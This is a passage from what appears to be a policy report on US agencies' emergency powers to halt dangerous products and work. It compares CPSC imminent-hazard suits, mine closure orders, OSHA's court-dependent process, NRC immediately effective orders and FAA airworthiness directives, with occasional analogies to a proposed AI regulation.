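The Zipper was an amusement ride whose passenger cars turned over as they moved along a rotating boom. Some car doors opened in mid-air and riders fell out. CPSC's *Urgent Warning Issued on Zipper Amusement Park Ride* told the public to stay off it, and the Commission asked a court to halt every Zipper until the owners had fixed the doors. The manufacturer argued that a ride is not a consumer product, because riders never own or control it. In *Consumer Product Safety Com'n v. Chance Mfg. Co*, Judge Pratt (1977) disagreed, reasoning that people ride a Zipper for its own sake, whereas they take a lift or a subway train to get somewhere. He left for later the question of whether the Zipper was dangerous. In 1981 Congress removed permanently installed rides from the Commission's jurisdiction but let it keep travelling ones. The law review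 article *Consumers Taken for a Ride?* considers this split inconsistent with the spirit of the Consumer Product Safety Act.

The wiring case went less well for the agency. It began investigating in 1973, after reports of fires where aluminium wires met outlets and switches. In October 1977 it sued 26 companies, seeking immediate public warnings and then repairs in what it told Congress could be two million homes.

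In the D.C. Circuit's *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (1979), Judge Leventhal explained why section 12 is narrower than the agency's other powers. The Commission may investigate or regulate a danger "associated with" a consumer product, but it can sue under section 12 only if the dangerous thing is itself a consumer product. A house is not a consumer product, so a wiring system would count only if consumers customarily bought such systems separately. Leventhal thought that unlikely and sent the case back for findings, which left the Commission's authority to sue unsettled fifteen months after it had filed the case.

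### All-terrain vehicles: filed and settled on the same day

An all-terrain vehicle (ATV) has three or four low-pressure tyres, handlebars and a seat that the rider straddles. American sales more than tripled between 1980 and 1985, and most of the vehicles had three wheels. In May 1985 the Commission announced that it was considering a safety rule. By November 1986 it had reports of 644 deaths since January 1982, and it estimated that emergency rooms had treated 268,000 injuries, according to CPSC (1987). Around then it decided to seek refunds for owners of three-wheelers, and of four-wheelers intended for children under 16.

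Another year went by before the government sued. The estimated toll had reached 880 deaths and 300,000 injuries, and about half the victims were under 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Panel Confirms 3-Wheel ATV Ban*. On 30 December 1987 the Justice Department, acting for the Commission, filed a section 12 case against Honda, Yamaha, Suzuki, Kawasaki and Polaris. According to the summary of the complaint in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Consent Decree* (1988), the government argued that the vehicles looked harmless but demanded skill and constant attention, and that the companies advertised them as family fun with little mention of the risks. It wanted warning labels, industry-funded training, a publicity campaign and a voluntary programme to buy back three-wheelers and any adult-sized four-wheelers bought for children.

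The court entered a preliminary settlement the same day. The final version followed on 28 April 1988 and was to last ten years. The companies admitted no fault, but they agreed to stop selling three-wheelers and to take back unsold ones from dealers. They had to offer training, put warning labels on new vehicles and recommend the larger models only for riders aged 16 or over. They also agreed to more than $8 million of corrective advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Makers of 3-Wheel ATVs Agree to Warn of Risks, Train Riders*.

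The settlement did not include refunds, which the industry had said would cost at least $1 billion, so owners kept more than a million three-wheelers. A former commissioner called this a "disaster" and predicted that deaths and injuries would not fall while those vehicles remained in use. Judge Gerhard Gesell, who had to approve the settlement, also had reservations. Signing it would limit what the Commission could do later, but rejecting it would delay every safety measure through slow litigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

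Enforcement was difficult, and the government later had to make further agreements with three of the companies because dealers were selling adult-sized vehicles to children. CPSC's *Government Agrees With Yamaha Honda And Kawasaki On Aggressive Steps* describes undercover inspections of about a quarter of their dealers each year for two years. In September 1991, consumer and paediatric groups told Gesell that the decree was ineffective and asked him to strengthen it, according to his *Memorandum on Motion to Intervene*.

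Evidence on injuries is mixed. *Manufacturer Consent Decrees had Little Effect on All-Terrain Vehicle Injuries in Children* (Lynch et al., 1998) reports little effect on children, based on the trauma registry of one Pittsburgh institution. Nationally, estimated emergency-room injuries fell from about 106,000 in 1986 to 54,500 in 1997. These findings are compatible because a trauma registry covers serious cases from one area, while the national estimate covers riders of every age. The national drop doesn't prove that the decree worked, since fewer people may have been riding.

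The Commission also abandoned the rule it had been considering (Federal Register, 1998). The settlement therefore took the place of a rule, but it bound only the five companies that signed it, and only for ten years.

### Is the trigger too demanding?

The early cases give little support to the obvious explanation for section 12's rare use, which is its wording. Builders had installed the aluminium wiring years before the Commission sued, and riders had been dying on ATVs for more than five years. The agency evidently thought a continuing danger could be imminent, much as judges did in the hazardous waste cases. No known ruling in the four cases contradicts that reading.

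The greater obstacle is that the government must prove a section 12 case to a judge by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that its account is more likely true than not. Dow Chemical, by contrast, had to show that the EPA's conclusions about its weedkiller had no foundation at all. Evidence of danger that is enough for an agency to issue its own order could therefore be too weak to win a trial.

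Trials are also expensive. The ATV decree gives "protracted and extremely costly litigation" as a reason for settling. Parties to a settlement tend to emphasise the cost of the alternative, but the wiring case supports their claim. A company facing a billion dollars in refunds has good reason to contest every point, including whether it makes a consumer product. Section 12 allows temporary relief, so a judge could act long before a trial ends. But 15 months after the Commission asked for such relief over the wiring, the appeals court was still deciding whether the case belonged in court.

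The need for a vote may also limit lawsuits, because section 12 leaves the decision to a commission with several members. The ATV refunds show how commissioners can weaken a case by changing their minds. But there is little public record of votes against suing, so it is difficult to know how many section 12 cases the commissioners turned down.

### Why the Commission negotiates instead

The best-supported explanation is that companies usually agree to a recall. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), the Commission tries to negotiate first because it generally has to hold a hearing before it can order a recall, and a company can then challenge the order in court. The Commission can also warn the public without the company's agreement, as it did over Peloton's treadmill in 2021.

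Negotiation is often quicker than a court case. According to an agency announcement reproduced by the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute, agreeing on a recall usually took 90 to 120 days. Under the Fast Track program, which began as a pilot in August 1995, the agency skips its preliminary finding that the product is defective, and the company recalls it within 20 working days. By the time of the announcement, the Commission had approved more than 228 such recalls. A negotiated recall also binds other sellers, since federal law forbids anyone to sell a product under a voluntary recall that the Commission helped arrange.

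The slower route under section 15 is a less convincing explanation. It spares the agency from proving that a danger is imminent, which helps with hazards that can wait, but a company that refuses to cooperate can delay a section 15 order for years. The Commission began a case against Amazon in July 2021 over products it stored and shipped for other sellers. A federal court in Maryland upheld the resulting orders, which covered more than 400,000 products, only in November 2026, according to CPSC. An agency worried about an urgent danger ought to prefer section 12. Section 15 may still reduce the number of lawsuits indirectly, because the prospect of a long case gives companies another reason to agree to a recall.

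If the Commission rarely sues mainly because it negotiates instead, it is likely to sue when a firm refuses to negotiate. Its operations plan for fiscal year 2026 made imminent-hazard suits a priority, particularly against "firms unwilling to conduct a voluntary recall", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026). The law firm could not tell from the published documents whether the agency had asked for a recall before it filed the 2026 suit.

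### The 2026 suit over water heaters

That suit concerns Lakkzoom immersion heaters, metal rods about the size of a curling iron that people put in baths, buckets and pools to warm the water. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) names a Chinese manufacturer and a Chinese seller, which sold more than 98,000 of them through a large American online marketplace, mostly for $20 to $40 each. The commission counted 235 fire-related incidents since December 2022, or about one for every 420 heaters, though some fires probably went unreported. The complaint describes burnt bathtubs, a destroyed hot tub and several narrow escapes, but no deaths.

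Commission staff tested the heaters in the ways customers had been using them. Three samples plugged in out of water began to emit flames after about a minute, and the burning plastic set fire to cotton cloth below within two and a half minutes. One heater with a quarter of its length in a bucket of water burned through the side of the bucket in less than two minutes. Rival heaters that switch themselves off when dry did not catch fire and cost about the same. This helps show that the risk is unreasonable, because buyers would lose very little if the dangerous model were no longer sold.

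These tests resemble the evidence for a capability-based hazard in AI, but the Commission could also point to fires in people's homes. A regulator judging an unreleased model would usually have no record of actual harm.

The government alleges an imminent danger, but in its complaint it seeks permanent relief and does not request a temporary order. It asks the court to stop sales and imports and to require a recall with full refunds. Buchalter (2026), another law firm, describes the case as a departure from the Commission's practice of negotiating recalls.

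The Commission was in an unusual state when the government filed the suit. President Trump had removed three of its five members in May 2025, and by July 2026 it had too few members for a quorum. His administration had also signalled that it wanted to abolish the agency and move its work to the Department of Health and Human Services. Despite this, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman set up a task force to find more section 12 cases. In the announcement by CPSC (2026), he described the section as a complement to the other powers the agency had mainly relied on. His support may matter as much as the sellers' reluctance, and one case is too few to separate their effects. Companies have also challenged the agency itself. In December 2026 a Maryland judge rejected Black & Decker's argument that the Commission's structure is unconstitutional, as Steele (2026) reported in *Black & Decker Can't Slip DOJ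 Suit Claiming DeWalt Defects*.

If the Commission wins its case over the heaters, the order might be hard to enforce. Arnold & Porter note that it is unclear whether either defendant has a presence in the United States, so a court could order refunds that nobody pays. An order would still have some effect, because the Act forbids anyone, including American retailers, to sell or import a product subject to a section 12 order. The Amazon ruling may also give the Commission a defendant it can reach, if a marketplace that stores and ships goods for foreign sellers shares responsibility for recalling them.

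## Why can a mine inspector stop work when a workplace inspector cannot?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that inspects most private workplaces, must persuade a judge before it can stop work that puts workers in danger, just as the Consumer Product Safety Commission must before it can stop the sale of a dangerous heater. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), also in the Labor Department, can clear part of a mine on the decision of one inspector. Congress passed the coal mine law that shaped this power in December 1969, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act a year later. The two laws described the danger in similar words.

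### Two definitions with different clocks

Section 802(j) of Title 30 of the U.S. Code defines an imminent danger in a mine as a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can abate (correct) it. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends on how long the repair would take.

Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (29 U.S.C. § 662) also requires a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm, either immediately or before the Act's ordinary enforcement procedure could remove the danger. That procedure starts with a citation, which sets a deadline for fixing the hazard. An employer who contests the citation in good faith does not have to fix the hazard until a review commission rules, which can take months or longer.

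Suppose a crane hook has a crack that will probably make it fail in six weeks, and replacing it would take an hour. In a mine this would not be an imminent danger, because there is plenty of time to replace the hook. In a factory it could be one, because the hook might fail while the employer was still contesting the citation. OSHA's standard, read literally, therefore covers more distant dangers than the mine standard does, so the difference in wording cannot explain why OSHA has the weaker power.

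| | Mine Act | Occupational Safety and Health Act | California's workplace law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon the harm must threaten | Before the condition can be put right | Immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger | "Imminent", with no period given |
| Who can stop the work | The inspector | A federal judge, at the Labor Secretary's request | The state inspector |
| When the employer gets a hearing | Afterwards, on request | Usually before the order | Within 24 hours of asking |

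### What a mine inspector's order does

Under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except people needed to remove the danger and certain officials and miners' representatives. The inspector must sign a written order that describes the danger in detail. The order lasts until an inspector determines that the danger and its causes are gone.

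The operator has 30 days to ask for a hearing before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that decides disputes over MSHA's orders. Neither the commission nor a court may pause the order in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act also limits early review of a provisional order, but its limits are milder because that order would lapse after 45 days.

Congress built up mine inspectors' power to stop work in stages, after disasters. According to McAteer's *The Use of Closure Orders and Notices of Violation*, two explosions in 1907 led to the creation of the Bureau of Mines, which had no power to inspect. Three gas explosions in 1941 led Congress to let the Bureau's staff into the mines, and an explosion that killed 119 miners in West Frankfort, Illinois, led to a limited closure power in 1952. That power covered only explosions, fires, floods and accidents with the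 lifts and cars that carry miners. In 1969 Congress extended it to any accident that could kill or injure even one person.

Many closures last only hours. In January 1971 an inspector shut a section of one mine over loose coal and badly spliced electrical equipment, and it reopened the same day, according to OpenJurist's *Phillips v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*. The miners' union contract there also let an elected safety committee close an area that threatened imminent danger.

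Longer closures also cost miners their wages. After a roof fall killed a man at the Meigs No. 2 mine in Ohio in July 1974, an inspector closed first that area and then the whole mine for about a week, and 126 miners claimed compensation for the lost work, according to a court opinion on Midpage, a legal research site. The present Mine Act gives miners less reason to hide a danger from an inspector, because it guarantees idled miners their pay for the rest of the shift and up to four hours of the next one, even if the order turns out to be wrong.

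### How probable must the accident be?

The leading case on the definition concerned float coal dust, which is fine enough to hang in the air and explode. In March 1972 an inspector found it along about 7,200 feet of conveyor belts at a Freeman Coal mine and ordered everyone out. The 80 men on shift switched to rock dusting, covering the coal dust with powdered stone to keep it from burning, and the mine reopened after 26 hours.

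Freeman objected that no dust was in the air, no methane had collected and nothing had ignited. An administrative law judge agreed that the danger was not imminent, but the Interior Department's appeals board, which heard these cases at the time, reversed him. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the order in an opinion by Judge Pell, *Freeman Coal Mining Company v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1974).

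Pell rejected Freeman's argument that "imminent" means "immediate". If an inspector had to wait until an accident was about to happen, it might happen while the miners were leaving. He also pointed out that the law allowed people to stay behind to remove the danger, which would make little sense if they were likely to die at once. Running the mine could throw the dust into the air, and this mine had a history of releasing methane. The size of the dust deposit counted too, partly because a larger one takes longer to clean up, and a danger that takes longer to fix qualifies more easily under a definition tied to repair time.

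The test approved in Pell is demanding as written. It requires that a reasonable person would think it "at least just as probable as not" that, if normal mining continued, the accident would happen before the danger was removed. The weld in the factory example has a one-in-twenty chance of bursting within a month. If a crew could drain the tank and mend the weld in three days, the chance of a burst during the repair would be about one in 200, so the order would fail.

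Nobody could seriously have thought that the Freeman mine had an even chance of exploding within 26 hours. The gap between the even-odds test and its application is plainer in *Old Ben Coal Corporation v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1975). In 1972 inspectors closed parts of two Old Ben mines on three occasions because of coal and dust deposits. On one of those occasions, the mine's own examiner had recorded the conditions for seven earlier shifts, and no accident had followed. The Seventh Circuit still upheld all three orders. Judge Perry's opinion repeated the even-odds test, but its reasoning depended on whether an inspector could reasonably fear that a spark would reach the dust before the miners had cleared it.

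The Fourth Circuit (1974) had stated the test without giving odds, asking whether the condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt a miner if normal mining continued before the danger was removed. The reference to normal mining mattered because the company, Eastern Associated Coal, had already withdrawn its miners voluntarily. If a voluntary withdrawal defeated the order, the company could send them back whenever it liked. The EPA gave much the same answer to the maker of the weedkiller DCPA.

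### How much discretion does the inspector have?

Old Ben Coal complained that one person could shut down its business without notice or a hearing. Perry agreed that the law gave inspectors this power and thought Congress had intended this, since gas and fire "do not wait" for hearings. He wrote that courts must support an inspector's decision unless there is evidence that the inspector abused his discretion or authority.

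Judge Pell, who had written the Freeman opinion, accepted that the inspector could act first but dissented on who should have to prove their case afterwards. The Interior Department's rules made the mine operator prove that the order was wrong. Pell thought the government should have to justify the order once the emergency was over, because the inspector knew what he had seen and why he had acted. When Old Ben asked for a rehearing, the majority partly accepted his view. The government had to present enough evidence to support the order if nobody rebutted it, and the operator then had to persuade the judge that no imminent danger had existed.

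In Rochester & Pittsburgh Coal Company (1989), the review commission held that an inspector needs considerable discretion because he must act at once. It also focused on a risk's potential to cause serious harm "at any time", a phrase inspectors could have read to cover almost any hazard in a mine.

The same body, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, narrowed it two years later in *Utah Power & Light Company* (1991). The case concerned two diesel scoops, 20-ton vehicles that hauled material through the Cottonwood mine in Utah. The driver sat sideways on one side of the machine and could not see much of the other side. The scoops had been in about 15 accidents in five years, mostly with parked pickup trucks, and none had caused a reportable injury.

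The miners' union complained in May 1990. The first inspector found that the company was dealing with the problem and took no action. His district manager asked another inspector, Jerry Lemon, to look again. On 12 July Lemon had a miner walk four feet to the side of a scoop, and the driver lost sight of him for 24 feet. In another test the driver could not see a pickup behind a corner. Lemon ordered both scoops out of the mine.

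An administrative law judge upheld the order because the scoops could cause serious harm at any time. The commission reversed him, explaining that "at any time" in the 1989 decision meant "at any moment", not some time in the future. The inspector must find a "reasonable potential" of death or serious injury within a short period, but he need not express it as a percentage. An inspector who orders people out without such a threat abuses his discretion, even if he acts in good faith.

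Lemon's tests didn't show such a threat because they didn't reflect how the miners worked. The scoop stood still during the tests, but in use it would have finished its turn and the driver would have seen the pickup. The company had already fitted brighter lights, banned parking in the main tunnels and made smaller vehicles give way. Most pickups carried strobe lights, and no scoop had ever hit a pedestrian. The commission added that Lemon could instead have required specific safeguards and given the company time to comply.

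The company won more than 15 months after the order was issued. It had already modified the scoops to get the order lifted, which happened after about eight weeks. An operator that wins on appeal may therefore gain little beyond clearing the order from its record, though that matters because an order can raise the penalty for a related violation.

By then, the *Freeman* test, which required at least even odds of an accident, had largely given way to one that accepted a lower likelihood but was stricter about how soon the harm had to be expected. The burden of proof had also shifted to the Labor Secretary, whom the commission faulted for failing to prove that the danger was imminent.

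### Why an OSHA inspector can only warn

An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger must warn the workers and the employer and tell them he is recommending court action. In practice he first asks the employer to remove the danger or the workers. If the employer refuses, the inspector posts a notice of the danger, and the Labor Department's lawyers can ask a federal judge for an order. The judge can issue one without hearing the employer, but such an order lasts at most five days.

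Workers can be ordered into danger before OSHA can stop the work, as happened at Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, in 1974. A wire screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from conveyors, and maintenance workers had to step on to it. On 28 June one of them fell through and died. On 9 July a colleague, Virgil Deemer, telephoned OSHA. The next night a foreman told Deemer and another man, Thomas Cornwell, to work on part of the old screen. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and later reprimanded them in writing.

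Earlier versions of the 1970 workplace safety bill would have let Labor Department officials close dangerous workplaces themselves. Congress dropped that power, which opponents thought too drastic for an official to use without a judge. It also dropped a proposal to let some workers stay away from toxic substances on full pay. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the company cited both decisions to argue that Congress had rejected any right to refuse dangerous work. The case concerned a Labor Department regulation that protected workers who refused a task if they reasonably feared death or serious injury, had no reasonable alternative and had no time to get help through OSHA.

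The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this history but unanimously upheld the regulation. It confirmed that the Act gives OSHA no power to close a workplace, and left workers to protect themselves in the hours before a judge can act. A worker who walks away from a screen cannot order the employer to repair it or clear anyone else from the area, and risks dismissal if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable. Deemer and Cornwell protected themselves by refusing an order, and lost pay that an idled miner would have received.

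OSHA rarely petitions a court, though no regular count of its petitions appears to exist. Employers usually remove the danger when an inspector points it out, for much the same reasons that companies agree to recalls. The Act lets an endangered worker sue if the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to seek an order, but this right is narrow in practice. In 2021 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim by meat-plant workers over COVID-19, reasoning that they could sue only if the Secretary had rejected an inspector's recommendation.

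States may run their own workplace safety programmes if these are at least as effective as OSHA's, and some give their inspectors the power that Congress withheld from OSHA's. In California, an inspector who finds an imminent hazard can forbid entry to a place or the use of a machine and attach a notice that only the state may remove. The ban must be limited to the immediate area of the hazard. The employer can demand a hearing within 24 hours, far sooner than a mine operator can count on getting one. Inspectors in Washington and Oregon have similar powers.

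The most likely reason for the federal difference is political. Mining was a single industry where disasters had repeatedly killed dozens of people at once, and it had been subject to federal closure orders since 1952. The 1970 Act covered nearly every private employer, most of whom had never seen a federal safety inspector. The Supreme Court has made a similar distinction about inspections. In 1978 it required OSHA to get a warrant if an employer refuses entry, but in 1981 it allowed MSHA to inspect mines without one.

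Mine inspectors are also on site more often than workplace inspectors. The law requires at least four full inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and MSHA spent an average of 41 hours inspecting each mine in fiscal year 2025. OSHA is responsible for millions of workplaces and inspects few of them in any year. The power to act on the spot is of little use to an inspector who is seldom there, and the same would be true for evaluators who test AI models.

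### Does the power save lives, and do inspectors abuse it?

No published yearly total of section 107(a) orders is known. MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* lists individual orders since January 2000, so anyone can count them by year. But it leaves out orders that MSHA, the commission or a court later cancelled, so it cannot show how often inspectors were wrong.

MSHA's annual figures in *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* use a broader category, "elevated enforcement actions", which presumably includes withdrawal orders and other severe measures.

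| Fiscal year | All citations and orders | Elevated enforcement actions | Deaths per 200,000 hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 162,293 | 7,766 | 0.0288 |
| 2000 | 118,966 | 3,120 | 0.0279 |
| 2010 | 172,088 | 6,037 | 0.0219 |
| 2021 | 76,983 | 1,462 | 0.0156 |
| 2025 | 87,372 | 1,777 | 0.0101 |

If the category does include them, inspectors issued at most 1,777 imminent danger orders in 2025 across 12,568 mines. That is still far more than the handful of emergency suspensions ever issued under pesticide law.

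Mining has become much safer. Accidents killed 242 miners in 1978 and 28 in fiscal year 2025. These figures don't show how much the closure power helped, because it predates them and because safety standards, training, machinery and the size of the workforce all changed over the same period. Severe enforcement fell along with the death rate, either because inspectors found fewer dangers or because they became more lenient. The 2010 death rate reflects the explosion at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine, which killed 29 men. In the year before the explosion, inspectors repeatedly ordered miners out of parts of the mine over violations, but those orders did not change the company's habits.

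The better argument for the power is how inspectors use it. Between 2010 and 2017, most imminent danger orders at metal and non-metal mines concerned falls, usually because a worker at a height had no fall protection or was not using it properly. A simple step such as putting on a harness would generally have made the task safe. Stopping that worker delays the job by a few minutes, and no court could act in time to help him. The orders probably prevent some deaths, though nobody knows how many.

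Comparing states would be a fairer test, since California inspectors can stop dangerous work and federal inspectors in Texas cannot. The comparison would still have to account for differences in penalties, safety standards and the number of inspectors.

The evidence of abuse is mainly individual cases such as the Utah scoops, where one inspector saw no need to act and another, sent by his manager, removed the machines. That looks like a mistake about the legal test, with no sign of bad faith. Reported decisions may also miss some errors, because a small business may comply with a doubtful order instead of appealing when fixing the fault is cheaper than hiring a lawyer.

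## How do nuclear and aviation regulators act before a hearing?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and certifies airlines and pilots. Both act against people who already hold their licenses or approvals, so they know the equipment before anything goes wrong and receive regular reports about it. The NRC can shut down a reactor and the FAA can ground an aircraft without going to a judge. The legal standards for these orders are among the loosest in US safety law, and most of the restraints on the agencies apply after they issue the order.

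### When a nuclear order takes effect at once

Under section 2.202 of its rules, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence by serving an order that sets out violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts it considers sufficient. It can do this even if the licence holder has not broken a rule. The holder ordinarily has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, and can contest the order before it takes effect.

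An immediately effective order binds the licence holder from the day it is issued. The NRC can issue one if it finds that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires", and it must give its reasons. This wording is nearly the same as the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for licences, and just as vague, since "interest" could cover matters that have little to do with radiation.

The NRC can also make an order immediately effective because a violation was wilful, even if it created no danger. A hospital that deliberately falsified its records of radiation doses could lose its licence the same day, even if nobody had received too high a dose. The agency cannot watch every licence holder, so it depends on honest records.

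Cost plays a limited role in the NRC's safety orders. When the agency imposes a new requirement on a reactor it has already approved, it must follow its backfit rule, which normally requires a substantial gain in safety that justifies the expense. The rule exempts changes needed for adequate protection of the public, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. A reactor owner therefore cannot defeat such an urgent order by pointing to lost electricity sales.

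### What counts as "adequate evidence"?

Until 1992, the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave recipients of an immediately effective order no separate way to challenge its timing. After an NRC paper proposed adding one, the agency let recipients ask a presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect. They must argue that the order, or the need for it to apply at once, is based not on "adequate evidence" but on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

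When it adopted the procedure, the NRC explained that evidence is adequate if trustworthy information would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges and think the order necessary. That is close to the probable cause police need for an arrest. The D.C. Circuit made the same comparison in 1972, in a case about a contractor the government had suspended for suspected misconduct.

When the NRC (2015) amended the rule, it clarified that the recipient of an order must start the challenge and produce evidence, but the agency's staff must persuade the presiding officer. The staff must answer a challenge within five days. The recipient can ask for live testimony but cannot use subpoenas or discovery (the process of obtaining an opponent's documents) for that purpose.

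Even a successful challenge may not reopen the plant. The presiding officer cannot pause an order while considering the challenge. If the officer finds the evidence inadequate, that decision goes to the NRC's commissioners and has no effect until they act on it. The order therefore stays in force until the commissioners, who head the agency that issued it, agree to lift it, unless a court intervenes.

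The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase for the government's burden at the hearing on a provisional order, but the NRC applies it to the narrower question of whether an order should take effect before the full hearing. At the full hearing, NRC staff must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, a stronger standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission also has to meet in court.

The bill sets a deadline for the hearing and decision, whereas the NRC only has to act "expeditiously" and can postpone a hearing for good cause, for instance to protect a criminal investigation.

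The adequate-evidence standard sets how strong the proof must be, but not how likely the harm must be. If the NRC regulated the factory tank, the falling gauge, the smell near the weld and the engineer's estimate would together probably be adequate evidence of a one-in-twenty chance of a burst. Whether that chance is high enough to justify draining the tank depends on the rest of the trigger. Similarly, an AI developer could accept every test result and still argue that the risk was too small, so the Secretary would have to defend a reading of "material" as well as the evidence.

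No yearly count of immediately effective orders appears to have been published. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024. Those totals also include fines and serious notices of violation, so the number of immediately effective enforcement orders must be lower.

### Peach Bottom: a shutdown without an accident

In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. Investigators also heard that operators had played video games and read material unrelated to their work. On 31 March, about a week after the first report, the agency ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the plant down. One of its two working reactors was running, and the other was already closed for refuelling.

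No equipment had failed and no radiation had escaped. But reactor safety depends on people who respond to alarms, and the NRC was concerned that managers had let the misconduct continue. It could act without estimating the chance of a meltdown because it no longer trusted the company to run the plant safely. A mine inspector who found a sleeping hoist operator would still have to meet the imminent danger test.

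The shutdown lasted about two years. Philadelphia Electric had to replace managers, retrain operators and satisfy the commissioners before it could restart the reactors. The first restarted in April 1989 and the second later that year. In 1988 the NRC also proposed a $1.25 million fine against the company and smaller ones against individual operators.

An order based on lost trust can be hard to end, because no single repair removes the problem and the company has to show over months that its staff and managers have changed. The NRC had a detailed licence and resident inspectors to help it judge the change, but the federal government has neither for AI developers. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, careless staff would justify an order only if their conduct helped create an imminent catastrophic risk.

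### Orders to every reactor after September 2001

The NRC can also use section 2.202 against a whole industry. On 25 February 2002, more than five months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it sent immediately effective orders to the licensees of all 104 operating commercial reactors, requiring them to strengthen security because the general threat of attack was higher. The NRC did not accuse any licensee of a violation in the orders, and it kept the details secret so that they would not help an attacker.

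More orders followed in 2003 on who could enter plants without an escort, how long guards could work, how to train them and what kind of attack a plant must be able to resist. The agency wrote many of these requirements into its ordinary regulations only in 2009. For about seven years, reactor security depended partly on emergency orders that the public had no chance to comment on first. Like the interim rules that agencies never finalise, the orders stayed in force long after the agency had time to follow the normal procedure.

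The NRC had put plants on the highest security alert within hours of the attacks and spent the following months deciding what to require permanently, so the delay before the first orders does not prove that the trigger was too strict. "Immediately effective" describes when a duty becomes binding, which may be long after the danger appears, and the deadline for finishing the work may be much later still. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, the NRC waited a year to issue three immediately effective orders and then gave reactor owners until as late as the end of 2016 to comply with some of them.

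### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

The wording of the trigger did not change during a broad revision of the NRC's rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the agency to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. The NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) removed several procedural provisions that November but left section 2.202 unchanged. The NRC (2026) published a revised enforcement policy in February that mainly changed examples of violations and the handling of lost radioactive sources.

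The NRC last amended section 2.202 on 30 March 2026. The section now refers to Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, but keeps both grounds for immediate effect and the "adequate evidence" challenge. The agency made a larger change in November, when it adopted faster schedules for disputes over licences. These schedules do not apply to enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

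The trigger is loose enough that the agency could still apply it differently without amending it. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposal for the November rule, explains that the executive order also directs the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing and related work. Commissioners who give those benefits more weight might be slower to find that the public "interest" requires a shutdown.

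### One unsafe aircraft and the rest of its design

Aviation law has a standard for acting on unsafe products that exist in many copies. Under *Airworthiness Directives* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance is unsafe and that the problem "is likely to exist or develop" in others of the same design. The directive is a rule that requires a repair, inspection, operating limit or grounding. According to a draft FAA manual, nobody may operate an affected product except as the directive allows.

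The FAA's test for issuing a directive is unusual because the agency must find that one product is unsafe, but only that others are likely to have or develop the same problem. Suppose a mechanic finds a cracked wing bolt on one aircraft in a fleet of 500, and tests show that metal fatigue caused the crack. The FAA can order every owner to check the bolt, though it has examined only one. If a forklift had hit that aircraft and cracked the bolt, the FAA would have no basis for a directive, because the others would be unaffected.

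The trigger does not define "unsafe," so the FAA can act on a defect that might kill hundreds of people or one that might injure a single mechanic. It also sets no time limit, and urgency affects only the procedure. For a defect that can wait, the agency proposes a directive and invites comments. For a more urgent one, it can adopt a final rule first and ask for comments afterwards, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. An emergency directive is faster still because the FAA sends it directly to owners and operators, and it binds them on receipt. Both shortcuts rely on the good cause exception described earlier.

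The FAA has a second power for cases that do not fit this test. Under section 46105(c) of the aviation law, set out in FindLaw's *Regulations and orders*, the Administrator can issue orders immediately if he or she "is of the opinion" that a safety emergency exists in air commerce and needs immediate action. The Administrator does not have to give notice or follow the usual procedural statutes. Section 46105 requires an ordinary FAA order to include the findings of fact behind it, but on a literal reading it exempts emergency orders from that requirement too.

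When the FAA issues an emergency order, it must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. A person affected by the order can also ask a federal appeals court to review it, and the court can suspend it for good cause.

A pilot or airline whose certificate the FAA suspends or revokes in an emergency has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days. If it disagrees with the FAA, it puts the order on hold while the appeal continues. No equivalent review exists for a directive that grounds a whole fleet, even though a grounding can cost an airline far more than the suspension of one pilot. Nuclear licence holders also have less protection, because the presiding officer cannot put an order on hold.

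### The 737 MAX: a warning and then a grounding

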